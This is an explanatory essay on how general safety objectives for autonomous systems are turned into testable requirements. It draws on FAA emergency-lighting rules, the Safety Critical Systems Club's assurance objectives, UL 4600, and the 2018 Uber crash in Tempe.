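# Certifying autonomous systems: turning general safety objectives into requirements for a particular system

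## How safety certification works and what autonomy changes

Safety certification is a formal decision, usually by a public authority or an independent body, that a system meets the safety rules that apply to it. Airliners must be certified before they carry passengers, and trains, ships and many medical devices need some form of certification too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does so in the EU. In Europe, private companies that governments have authorised as inspectors certify many medical devices, while American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. In every case, someone has to compare a particular system with a rule and decide whether the system meets it.

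That comparison is hard to make for autonomous systems, which decide and act without a person supervising them. Certification bodies and expert groups have published sets of safety objectives meant to apply to every such system, whether it drives, sails or reads medical scans. A typical objective is for the developer to define acceptably safe behaviour, which gives a test engineer nothing to measure. It is a *general objective*, meaning that it states what developers must achieve or show for any autonomous system, but not what that involves for a given one. A *specific requirement* is a statement about one system in one setting that engineers can build to and clearly judge as met or not met. Certification needs both, so someone has to turn the general objectives into specific requirements.

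### From law to evidence

Aviation has been turning general safety objectives into specific requirements for decades, and its procedure is worth learning from. A law empowers an authority to set safety standards, and the authority writes general objectives into regulations. It then accepts one or more *means of compliance*, which are methods, often technical standards, for showing that a design meets those objectives. Applying such a method to a particular design produces specific requirements. Tests or analyses then show whether the design meets them, and the authority bases its decision on that evidence.

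The applicant does most of the work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a company seeking approval for an aircraft design must show compliance with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it did so, and sign a statement certifying that it has complied. The FAA also makes its own finding. Beforehand, the two sides agree on a certification basis, which lists the requirements for that project, and a certification plan, which sets out the tests that will show whether the design meets them.

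Regulators differ in how much they leave to the means of compliance, and the FAA leaves a lot for small aeroplanes. Its *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) lets manufacturers meet performance-based regulations by following consensus standards, which industry committees write. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accepted means of compliance* (2024) requires the FAA's acceptance of each means of compliance, and the FAA can accept one with edits. The current list, the FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), includes a guide from the standards organisation ASTM to calculating an aircraft's electrical load, on condition that the reader replaces "should" with "must" throughout. With "should", an inspector would have to argue about whether the applicant had a good reason not to follow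 the guide.

### One emergency light, from statute to test

*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving advanced AI models much as the FAA approves aircraft, quotes a rule about cabin emergency lights to show how exact aviation requirements can be. Each light's power supply must keep it at "the required level of illumination" for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, "at the critical ambient conditions". The rule specifies the duration, but a test engineer also needs to know how bright the light must be and how cold the cabin will be.

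Aircraft certification starts with a statute, Title 49 of the United States Code, which directs the FAA to set minimum safety standards for aircraft and issue certificates to designs that meet them. The standards for large aeroplanes include section 25.812, on emergency lighting, which is still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design and Construction* (2026). Its most general paragraph, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), requires that when smoke hides every light more than four feet above the aisle floor, markings near the floor let each passenger see the escape path along the aisle and readily identify each exit.

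The FAA deliberately wrote the rule as an objective and left the design open. Its advisory circular *Floor Proximity Emergency Escape Path Marking* (1989) explains that the agency had studied point lights, floodlights, strips, reflective materials and other markings, and had found none clearly superior enough to require by law. The circular, which the FAA still lists as active, is guidance, not regulation. Applicants can follow it, using a method the FAA already accepts, or propose another.

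Other parts of section 25.812 set the required brightness. Along the main aisle, measured at armrest height every 40 inches, the illumination must average at least 0.05 foot-candle (about half a lux), with no reading below 0.01. The floor of the passageway to each floor-level exit must receive at least 0.02 foot-candle.

The circular gives the missing temperature. An applicant can use the test conditions in DO-160B, an industry standard for environmental testing of airborne equipment, or work through three scenarios the FAA has found acceptable. In one, the aeroplane stands unheated for eight hours at −40°F, the crew warm the cabin for two hours, and the pilots then abort a take-off at −40°F. Another begins with eight hours on the ramp at 120°F. In the third, the aeroplane cruises at maximum altitude for as long as it can, makes an emergency descent and lands at −40°F.

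Together, these give a specific requirement for one battery pack in one aeroplane. After eight hours at −40°F and two hours of warming, the pack must keep the aisle lights at an average of 0.05 foot-candle or more for ten minutes. A technician can check this with a cold chamber and a light meter. The FAA also accepts analysis, tests on a real aeroplane, or any mix of these as evidence.

Trials with people in a dark cabin are better evidence than light-meter readings of whether passengers can find the exit. Under the 1989 circular these trials are optional, but an applicant who runs them should use at least three test subjects per marking configuration, none of them crew or mechanics who work on the aeroplane. Each subject has to reach an exit alone, without significant hesitation, and show an observer what identified it.

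This arrangement works well until the technology changes. In the 1990s manufacturers began to sell floor strips that absorb cabin light and glow in the dark. The strips have no power supply, so the ten-minute battery test did not apply to them. The FAA responded with a second circular, *Floor Proximity Emergency Escape Path Marking Systems Incorporating Photoluminescent Elements* (1997), which raises the minimum number of test subjects to ten and describes how to prepare the strips. In one of the agency's own trials, staff charged the strips at a dim 25 lux for 30 minutes and left them in darkness for 150 minutes before anyone tried to find the way out. Those trials had covered only a single straight aisle, so the FAA approved the strips only for marking the main aisle. Exits and cross-aisles still needed battery-powered markers.

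A newer example is the FAA's *Special Conditions* for Textron aeroplanes (2026), added to the rulebook in March 2026. Textron, a maker of business jets, wanted to use rechargeable lithium batteries in the power supply for its emergency lights, and existing regulations did not adequately cover how such batteries fail. The special conditions add nine requirements for three named models. One requires an automatic means of disconnecting an overheating battery from its charger, because the chemical reactions happen too fast for a person to intervene. An engineer can test that requirement almost as written. Another requires "safe cell temperatures" under all foreseeable operating conditions, but someone still has to work out which temperatures are safe.

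### The basic terms

A driverless shuttle bus on a hospital campus will serve to illustrate the remaining vocabulary.

An *autonomous system* makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision or control. A shuttle that decides when to pull out from a stop is autonomous in that respect, unlike one that a remote operator steers. The system's *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which its developer intends it to act on its own. For the shuttle, this might be the campus roads in daylight, without snow, at up to 25 km/h. Some sources call this the "operational design domain" or "operational domain model".

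A *hazard* is a state or event that can lead to harm, such as the shuttle moving towards a pedestrian it has not detected. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so this hazard poses a greater risk at 25 km/h than at walking pace.

A *learned component* is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. In the shuttle, it could be the image classifier that identifies pedestrians in camera images.

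*Verification* means checking that the system meets its stated requirements. If the specification requires the shuttle to stop within four metres from 15 km/h, an engineer verifies this by measuring its stopping distance on a test track. *Validation* means checking that the requirements are the right ones. A shuttle that passes the four-metre test would still fail validation if four metres is too long for a road where patients step out from between parked ambulances.

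A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The shuttle's developer would use its test results, speed limit and route to argue that it is safe enough for this campus, and would have to rework the argument before running the same vehicle in city traffic.

### What software standards check

Software has its own certification standards. The best known in aviation is DO-178C, which the FAA accepts as a means of compliance for software on board aircraft. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) groups it with the railway standard EN 50128 and the car standard ISO 26262 as documents that engineers, regulators and subject experts developed slowly and by consensus. The white paper came from a working group whose members, including people from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French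 national railway, use such standards in their work.

Under DO-178C, system engineers and safety analysts give the software team requirements for what the software must do, along with a level from A to E that reflects how much harm a failure could cause. The team refines those requirements in stages until programmers can write code from them. It traces each piece of code back to a requirement and tests each requirement. At the higher levels, it also measures how much of the code those tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

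This process is very good at finding software that departs from its requirements. The standard also has the team review the requirements for accuracy, consistency and agreement with what the system engineers handed over, but the software process has little power to correct what they handed over. Measuring code coverage can expose code that no requirement calls for, but not a necessary behaviour that is missing from both the requirements and the code. For example, if the controller for the emergency lights is required to keep them on for ten minutes and a real evacuation takes fifteen, the software can pass every check and still leave the cabin dark for the last five minutes. DO-178C mostly covers verification and relies on somebody else having done the validation.

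### What autonomy changes

For a conventional machine this reliance is usually tolerable, because a trained person fills in whatever the requirements leave out. Even the emergency lights depend on people. The flight crew arm them with a switch in the cockpit, and a warning light comes on if they forget. The floor markings show passengers where the aisle and the exits are, but in most cabins they don't have to show which way to go. The FAA's circular leaves that choice to passengers, who judge it by the crowding, the smoke and fire, and which exits are usable.

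If floor lights chose the exit and directed people to it, the lamps and batteries could stay the same, and every existing test would still apply. But someone would have to decide how much smoke at one exit justifies sending people to a longer queue at another, what the lights should do when a sensor reading conflicts with a flight attendant's judgment, and whether to send passengers past a near exit that may be jammed. Cabin lighting regulations don't cover these decisions because, until now, a person on the spot has made them.

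The same thing happens on a far larger scale when software replaces a driver, a ship's officer or a pilot. Authorities have traditionally certified the machine and licensed the human separately. Licence examiners test a sample of a candidate's abilities and assume the rest. They have no written requirement that a driver should slow down when a ball rolls into the road, because nearly any adult who can pass the test will expect a child to follow it. When software replaces the driver, either an engineer has to write that behaviour down as a requirement or the system has to learn it from data.

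Developers who use machine learning don't have to write everything down, but they lose much of what DO-178C relies on. Delseny and colleagues point out that learning algorithms are fundamentally stochastic, while classical ones are essentially deterministic, and that a learned component's behaviour depends on data rather than instructions. A reviewer can trace a line of code back to the requirement that called for it, but can't do the same for the shuttle's pedestrian classifier, because training adjusted its many parameters together and no single one is there to recognise wheelchairs. The white paper covers only the easier case, in which training ends before the system enters service.

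The new batteries in Textron's jets posed a smaller problem. Engineers already knew that lithium cells can overheat, catch fire, or leak toxic gas and corrosive fluid, so the FAA could write a requirement against each hazard. It had already sought public comment on substantially the same conditions several times and received no substantive objections. There is no comparable set of settled requirements for good judgement in traffic.

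Some of the existing method carries over. Under the University of York's *Defining safety requirements*, part of its guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems, developers should specify what the system must achieve in operation to be sufficiently safe, starting from how hazards may arise, and then refine those high-level requirements into more detailed ones. According to the guidance, essentially standard approaches should work in most cases. That is plausible for the technique itself, since engineers have long refined requirements, though mostly for machines with a competent person at the controls.

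## What the general objectives say

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022) is meant to give engineers a starting point for refining the requirements of any autonomous system. It lists 44 objectives that apply as much to a self-driving car as to software that reads medical scans. A working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club, a UK-based professional network of engineers, academics and regulators, wrote the document. The University of York recommends it to readers of its own safety guidance.

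The working group has published four editions of the objectives. The first, Alexander, Ashmore and Banks's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2019), was a "draft for discussion" that nobody had yet used in practice, and it covered only the software and hardware that turn an input into an output. The 2020 edition covered the whole system, and the 2022 edition drew on experience from a number of projects. The latest, the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), has the same stated aim and scope as the 2022 edition. Earlier editions compared the objectives with other guidance to check for gaps. The group has since moved those comparisons to a supporting volume of the same name (2024) because, it said, it now had confidence in the content. The wordings quoted below come from the 2022 edition.

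### Three levels

The objectives fall into three levels. The *platform* is the whole system that serves the user, such as a car, or a diagnosis application with its scanner, patient records and networks. A *computation* turns an input into an output, usually by running a learned component on particular software and hardware. The *autonomy architecture* is between the two, and consists of the checks and back-ups that connect a computation to the platform and stop the computation's mistakes from doing harm.

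| Level | Main concern | Self-driving car | Medical diagnosis application | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | What the system should and should not do | The car | The application | 14 |
| Autonomy architecture | Tolerating faults | Sensor health checks, sanity checks on the route | Integrity checks on the image, use of several classifiers | 11 |
| Computation | Preventing faults | Planning a route | Classifying an image as benign or malignant | 19 |

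One problem can involve all three levels. Suppose a car trained on images from clear weather drives into fog. At the computation level, its developers need a way to detect that the camera images no longer resemble the training data. At the architecture level, the system has to respond when it detects this. At the platform level, the objectives require someone to decide beforehand which responses are safe.

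Each objective comes with an explanation of why it matters and some suggested techniques, none of them compulsory. Developers can regroup the objectives to suit their project, but they should produce evidence that they have met each one, or argue that it needs only light treatment. The term "autonomous" is deliberately left undefined. A general definition is difficult, but people are expected to recognise an autonomous system when they see one.

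### Five objectives, word by word

Each of the five objectives below comes with examples of the requirements it might become for the car and for the diagnosis application. The numbers are made up, and a real system would need many more requirements.

**"Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined" (PLT1-2).** "Behaviour" here means what someone outside the platform could observe. The paper suggests analysing events such as the vehicle stopping too late, rather than the brakes engaging too late. "Safe" can cover more than injuries. The paper proposes treating an unsafe outcome as a loss to at least one stakeholder, so pollution would count as a loss to people living nearby. "Acceptably" implies a threshold, but the objective doesn't give one or specify who sets it.

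"Defined" means defined for this platform in its intended operating domain. The developer may also have to decide what safe operation means outside that domain, and to choose a safe state the platform can stay in for a long time. For a car, the obvious choice is to stand still, but this is dangerous on a level crossing or in a motorway lane.

The developers of the car and the diagnosis application could not reuse each other's requirements. The car's definition might include leaving at least 1.5 metres when it overtakes a cyclist, and stopping clear of junctions and level crossings within 20 seconds of losing its forward camera. The diagnosis application might have to refer at least 98% of malignant scans to a radiologist within one working day, and give no result for patients under 18.

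After trying the 2020 edition on real projects, the working group slightly clarified the wording of PLT1-2 and found that it no longer needed the next objective, PLT1-3. The 2022 edition still has an empty entry under that number.

**"Safety-related demands on people interacting with the platform are reasonable" (PLT3-1).** Autonomous systems can still depend on people to monitor them and take over in unusual situations, or to calibrate their sensors. What is reasonable depends on who those people are. The authors would ask less of an ordinary member of the public than of specially selected, trained and certified staff. They also point out that people may have to repeat these tasks many times, so data on human reliability and attentiveness can help decide what is reasonable.

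For the car, the requirement might be that nine out of ten owners can clean a blocked sensor correctly within two minutes, guided only by the message on the screen. For the application, it might be that radiologists reviewing 40 results an hour catch at least 90% of the errors the hospital has planted among them. Both requirements need to be tested in trials with people, much like the FAA's dark-cabin trials.

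**"Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated" (ARC1-2).** Test results for a learned component are weak evidence of how it will behave on inputs unlike those in its training and test data. The platform therefore has to detect such inputs and handle them sensibly.

"Inconsistent" is hard to define. The simplest method discussed is to record the smallest and largest value of every feature in the data. If these are *mᵢ* and *Mᵢ* for feature *i*, an input *x* counts as consistent when *mᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Mᵢ* for every *i*. The accepted inputs form a box, which can include large regions that contain no data. In a well-known data set of iris flowers, for example, petal length and width are related. A very wide, very short petal could pass both range checks even though no iris has one.

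Developers could instead measure the distance from a new input to the nearest known sample, or train several models separately and treat high uncertainty among them as a warning. Someone still has to choose the distance or the level of uncertainty that triggers a response.

"Tolerated" covers several responses. The architecture could reuse the last good input, take a value from another sensor, or mark the output as invalid. For the car, the requirement might be to slow to 20 km/h within four seconds once three camera images in a row exceed a set distance from the training data. The application might return "not assessed" and alert a radiologist whenever a scan comes from a scanner model missing from its training data. Returning no assessment is usually safe for the application, though it causes some delay, but a car moving at 50 km/h has to keep steering while its software selects a response.

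**"Incorrect computation outputs are tolerated" (ARC1-5).** If every wrong output counts as a failure, the authors expect even the best learned components to fail orders of magnitude more often than traditional safety-critical software. They sketch three designs that could cope with this:

- Conventional software checks each output and reruns the computation when it finds an error.
- Several computations run in parallel and vote. If they share much of their training data, they may also share mistakes.
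- A switch chooses between the learned component and simple conventional software that performs worse but is always safe.

The car might use a checker that rejects, within 50 milliseconds, any route that goes the wrong way down a one-way street. The application might report "benign" only if three classifiers, trained on scans from different hospitals, all give that result. Neither would catch every error. The route checker would accept a legal road that was flooded, and all three classifiers could miss the same tumour. "Tolerated" can't sensibly mean that no error gets through, but the objective doesn't specify how many may.

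**"The algorithm is verified with an appropriate level of coverage" (COM2-5).** Code coverage works poorly for neural networks because many of them perform the same calculation whatever the input, so a single test could run all the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs. Researchers have proposed counting which artificial neurons the tests activate, but this measure is not directly equivalent to code coverage.

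Another approach is to sort the inputs into categories and test combinations of them. Suppose the team behind the car's pedestrian detector distinguishes five kinds of weather, four types of road and three levels of traffic. That gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. If the team only needs to test every *pair* of conditions, such as rain with heavy traffic, it can do so with 20 well-chosen tests. The choice between 20 and 60 depends on whether the team thinks some failures appear only when three conditions coincide, which it can't determine from the word "appropriate".

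The car's requirement might be at least 500 test images for each of the 60 combinations. The application's requirement might be 200 malignant and 200 benign scans from every scanner model in each of four age bands.

### What the authors leave open

The Safety Critical Systems Club says it "occasionally" uses terms such as "appropriate" and "suitable" to keep the guidance widely applicable, and it expects users to describe and justify how they have interpreted them. Those two words, or the variants "appropriately" and "inappropriate", occur in 12 of the 44 objectives, which is more often than "occasionally" suggests. The objectives also use "acceptably", "reasonable" and "sufficient", which are not included in that count.

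The objectives also leave out the details of certification, such as when to approach a regulator and what to discuss, because these differ between domains. They barely mention legal requirements, and they are written on the assumption that developers will follow existing standards for general safety engineering. A developer who met all 44 objectives would still have to find out what the relevant authority wanted.

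In 2022 the authors did not yet consider the objectives "proven through use". Some projects had applied them, but the case for them was more theoretical than practical. The authors listed as a known issue that in many cases it was unclear how best to satisfy an objective, or how to demonstrate that a developer had done so. This matters more for certification than the vague wording does, because even if a developer defines "appropriate", an inspector still needs some way to check the result.

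### Adjusting the effort to the risk

Few developers could justify the same effort for a minor function as for one that could kill someone. Safety standards therefore assign each function an *integrity level*, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check it, based on the risk if it fails. Levels A to E in DO-178C are one such scheme. The club calls integrity levels "criticality levels" and recommends using existing schemes.

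Developers should grade the criticality of each computation, architecture and platform separately and justify each grade. A computation of low criticality can then be part of a highly critical platform, as long as something else catches its errors. In the design with a safety switch, for instance, developers could base much of the proof of safety on the switch and the simple back-up software, so they would need to prove less about the learned component.

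DO-178C drops some objectives at lower levels, while IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, changes the techniques from level to level. The club keeps all 44 objectives at every level and varies the effort and the amount of evidence. Developers who leave out a technique that could plausibly have added confidence should record and explain the omission. For a highly critical system, the explanation has to be very strong.

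An appendix illustrates this for the computation objectives, using two levels called "Basic" and "Very High". For test coverage (COM2-5), Basic requires one activity, checking that verification "suitably covers" the inputs expected in operation. Very High adds seven more, including tests with hostile inputs and formal methods (mathematical proofs about behaviour). The table is much easier to apply to conventional software because it requires the equivalent of DO-178C Level D at Basic and Level A at Very High. An auditor can look up what Level A involves, but has no such reference for "suitably covers". The authors have less confidence in these tables than in the objectives.

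### UL 4600, a more detailed alternative

The American standard UL 4600, now in its third edition (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023), has a narrower scope. It covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it would apply to the self-driving car but not to the diagnosis application. It requires manufacturers to build a safety case, whereas the club leaves the form of the argument open.

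UL 4600 also gives developers more specific prompts. Its lists are deliberately incomplete, and design teams have to add whatever matters for their own vehicle and operating domain. When the club compared its objectives with a 2019 draft of UL 4600, it noted that the draft explicitly mentioned animals. The club's corresponding objective, PLT4-1, refers only to "elements of the environment relevant to the safe operation of the platform". According to the standard's publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, a safety case for a large fleet will contain answers to thousands of questions, such as what happens if mud covers a sensor.

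A question about mud is closer to a test than PLT4-1 is, but it still doesn't specify how much mud or how soon the truck must stop. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) offers a framework for building one. Wagner and Carlan both work for Edge Case Research, which helped UL develop the standard, so even people close to UL 4600 saw a need for more guidance.

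The delivery firm Gatik bases its safety case framework on UL 4600, UL Standards & Engagement reports. But conforming to UL 4600 is not the same as certification, because the standard does not require an outside assessor, as the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains.

### Why write objectives so generally?

One reason to keep objectives general is to avoid rewriting the same guidance for each industry. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* accepts that domains differ in detail and in their standards, but argues that many of the underlying challenges look similar. UL's experience with trucks supports this. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, a panel working on a separate standard for autonomous trucks decided that trucks did not differ enough from cars to need one,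 so UL added trucks to the existing standard.

The same objectives are harder to apply to medical software than to trucks and cars, which share the same roads. Objective PLT4-2 requires the platform to maintain "situational awareness" of its environment. For the diagnosis application, the Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that this could mean knowing the type of scanner and the patient's current medication. This interpretation is usable, but someone writing only for hospitals would probably have asked for the right patient data.

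The stronger reason for general wording is that technology changes faster than standards. ARC1-2 originally referred to "training, test and verification data", which assumed that developers train a system on a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying out actions and receiving rewards, so the phrase became "training inputs" in 2022, after two years.

The club also compared its objectives with a 1996 list of what a standard for neural networks in safety-critical systems should contain, and found that they covered every relevant item. The comparison was approximate, and the club was assessing its own work, but it suggests that the basic concerns have changed much less than the technology.

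Philip Koopman, the Edge Case Research engineer who worked with UL on UL 4600, likewise argues that the standard's approach helps ensure safety without overly constraining a fast-changing technology.

General wording also avoids prescribing a safeguard that helps one system and endangers another. In its 2020 checklist for trustworthy AI, an EU expert group asks whether developers have provided a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. A button that simply cut the power would be harmless in most scan-reading software but could leave a car stationary in a motorway lane. The club's objectives require safe behaviour despite faults and foreseeable misuse, and leave the choice of safeguard to people who know the system. UL also expected that later standards for particular products would adapt UL 4600 to specialised uses.

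## Why a general objective cannot serve as a requirement

General wording lets one document cover cars, ships and diagnostic software, but it leaves each project without anything its engineers can build to. It would be easy to treat this as a drafting problem and ask for tighter wording. The stronger claim is that no statement general enough to cover every autonomous system can also serve as a requirement for one of them. The argument for it has four premises:

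1. An objective has no pass or fail result until someone fixes the meaning of its terms.
2. What is safe depends on the setting, so the same words lead to different requirements for different systems.
3. Older safety rules relied on a human operator's unwritten competence, which someone now has to write down.
4. The usual method of breaking a task down into requirements works poorly for open environments and learned behaviour.

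Vague terms and differing settings are a problem even for emergency lights. Autonomy adds two more problems, the loss of the operator and a weaker method for replacing what the operator knew.

### No result until the terms are fixed

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper by a working group of the engineering society IEEE, treats precise, consistent and complete requirements as a prerequisite for verification. According to the paper, people expect a human decision-maker to do whatever is "reasonable", but what is obviously reasonable to a person is very difficult to write down as requirements for a machine.

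Courts, though, regularly decide whether a driver behaved reasonably, so a vague term can produce a verdict. But that verdict comes after the event and concerns one person's conduct on one occasion. An engineer needs the answer before building anything, and needs some confidence that the inspector will reach the same one. The premise holds if "result" means one that the engineer and the inspector could both have predicted.

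Adding a number to a general objective isn't enough to make it a usable requirement. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. A car either meets this target or doesn't, but collecting enough real-world data to check would mean running unverified cars on public roads for a long time. With conventional machines, engineers work backwards from such a target to the reliability they need from each sensor, actuator and controller.

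Rules about behaviour need similar treatment. Another of the paper's examples is a rule that a vehicle must stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees. A test engineer can measure that distance with a tape, but the camera software, the software that decides to stop, and the brakes each need their own requirement. The requirement for the camera software might specify how far away it must recognise a person in the dark. Even if engineers can verify each part separately, they may still have trouble showing that the parts together will stop the vehicle in time.

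### The setting changes the requirement

In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, covering areas from nuclear sites to shipping, met in Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes the four robots the participants used as case studies. All four run on batteries, so an objective such as "the system responds safely to low power" would apply to each.

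The underwater robot, which inspects the poles of a pier, returns to the surface when its battery runs low. The drone, which looks for fires and sprays them, flies back to its starting point or lands immediately. For the nuclear robot, which photographs a room containing radioactive material, the developers assume a charging station outside the room, where people can get to it. The rail robot, which patrols beside the track looking for landslips, must avoid running low at all. It must also stay out of areas where the railway is operating, so heading straight for the nearest charger might be the wrong response. Switching off would be worst for the drone, because it would fall.

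Some settings are similar enough to share requirements. UL found that trucks and cars could share a standard, and the Manchester participants also found common ground between their sectors. Requirements therefore don't have to be written from scratch for every new robot. But someone still has to check that two settings are alike in the ways that matter, and a general objective doesn't help with that check.

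### Competence nobody wrote down

Under the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, the car safety standard, engineers could treat each function of a car as self-contained. *Defining Autonomous Functions Using Iterative Hazard Analysis and Requirements Refinement* points out that the driver was responsible for anything outside those functions. A team could therefore show that the brakes worked without having any requirement for when to use them.

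Much of what a human operator contributed is easy to overlook until it's missing. The Manchester group that discussed the rail robot noted that human-operated systems can often deal with trespassers better than autonomous ones. Leahy and colleagues describe a car whose brakes have weakened. A competent driver would decide, without consulting a rule, whether to brake earlier, stop, or carry on only in less hazardous conditions. A software monitor can detect that the car no longer slows down as quickly as it should, but it can't make that decision by itself.

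Competent driving sometimes includes knowing when to break a traffic rule. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) discusses a car that could pass an obstacle in its lane by crossing a solid centre line. Other drivers would expect it to cross, and a car that kept to the law might be hit from behind. If its developers decide that it may cross, they have to specify how far ahead it must be able to see before it does, and what it should do if an oncoming car appears halfway through.

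Developers do not have to write all of this down, since a system can learn some of it from examples of good driving. But they then need a way to check whether the system has learned it, and "drives like a competent person" is no easier to test than "acceptably safe".

### Where refinement breaks down

Aircraft engineers refine requirements in stages, from the whole aircraft to individual pieces of software, a process they call flow-down. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warned that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

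The word "fully" matters because, in the same paper, EASA includes requirements definition in the evidence that authorities should look for, alongside testing and in-service monitoring. EASA evidently expects flow-down to cover part of the behaviour and wants other evidence for the rest.

Open environments cause problems even when engineers have written all the code themselves. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, compare two ways for a mobile robot to avoid people. An emergency stop is simple, but it often stops the robot unnecessarily. Steering around a person keeps the robot working, but the software has to predict how fast and in which direction the person will move, and allow for what might be hidden from its sensors. If the robot works in an open yard with cyclists and other moving objects, and the safety engineers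 have overlooked one type of object, it can steer badly even though it follows its specification exactly.

Machine learning lets developers avoid writing a full specification, but Burton and colleagues argue that developers then have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches what they intended. They call this the "no free lunch" effect. In their illustration, a classifier assigns an 83% probability to a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it assigns the same object a 26% probability of being human and a 67% probability of being a road sign.

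If engineers can't fully refine a task into requirements, they have good reason not to expect a finished list. Someone could argue that specific requirements are therefore futile too, but an incomplete list wouldn't make the general objective any easier to test.

### The semantic gap

Safety engineers call what gets lost between what people want from a system and what they write down the *semantic gap*. In *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues described an increasing gap in automated driving. They argued that part of the driving task is only implicit, which makes it harder to show that the safety requirements are complete and correct at each stage of ISO 26262. They recommended adding more stages of refinement and amending the standard to prescribe them. Shorter steps should at least make it easier to see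 where part of the intended meaning was lost.

Burton and colleagues define the gap as the difference between the intended functionality, which is partly implicit and ambiguous, and the explicit specification that developers build from. They trace it to three causes: the environment is complex and unpredictable, so is the system, and people hand it more and more decisions.

Their clearest example is AI Clinician, an experimental program that advises on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. It uses 48 variables from the electronic record to place the patient in one of 750 states, then recommends a dose of fluids and a dose of drugs that raise blood pressure, each on a five-point scale. Doctors want it to help the patient recover, but its designers specified the goal as choosing actions likely to move the patient towards higher-scoring states.

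The record omits some of the fluid a patient loses and some of what a doctor notices at the bedside, so the program might recommend more fluids for someone who visibly has too much fluid already. It also ignores the patient's history. The program can give bad advice without malfunctioning, and a test that compared its output with its specification would pass, because the information that makes the advice wrong is missing from both.

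Developers can narrow the gap by requiring the system to do less. Car companies, for instance, restrict driverless vehicles to mapped areas and limit learned components to well-defined tasks. Burton and colleagues point out that these restrictions reduce what the system can do. Simplification can also create a new hazard, as it did in the sepsis program, where limiting the inputs made the problem manageable but removed the information that would have revealed that a patient had too much fluid.

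In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) use the term *specification uncertainty* for doubts about what to require of a system. These include doubts about what counts as acceptably safe behaviour in every situation that developers can reasonably anticipate. Developers must define that behaviour to meet objective PLT1-2, which describes it in almost the same words.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian outside a crossing

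On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, while an operator supervised from behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data.

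The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, which made it hard to detect that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and it generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane.

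The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the street, because there was no crosswalk there. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

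The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and to brake no harder than 7 metres per second squared. If that much braking could not prevent the crash, the software was to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

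A rough calculation puts the car's stopping distance from 45 mph at about 42 metres, given Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. The car was more than 100 metres away when its radar first detected the woman. It could have braked hard enough to stop in time, but it could not reliably predict that she would keep walking into its lane.

A more specific requirement could have required the software to predict the path of anyone or anything on the road from its observed movement, whether or not there was a crossing nearby, and to keep using earlier observations if the classification changed. Engineers could have tested this. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, later recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard 2017 Volvo XC90, using Volvo's own emergency braking, either avoided the dummy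 or hit it at a much lower speed.

Uber already knew enough to require its software to handle people crossing between junctions, but it had not done so. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians, and the operators' training covered jaywalkers.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to account for jaywalking, keep an object's history, and brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, an updated version classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran the simulation, and the updated version included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much any one requirement would have helped.

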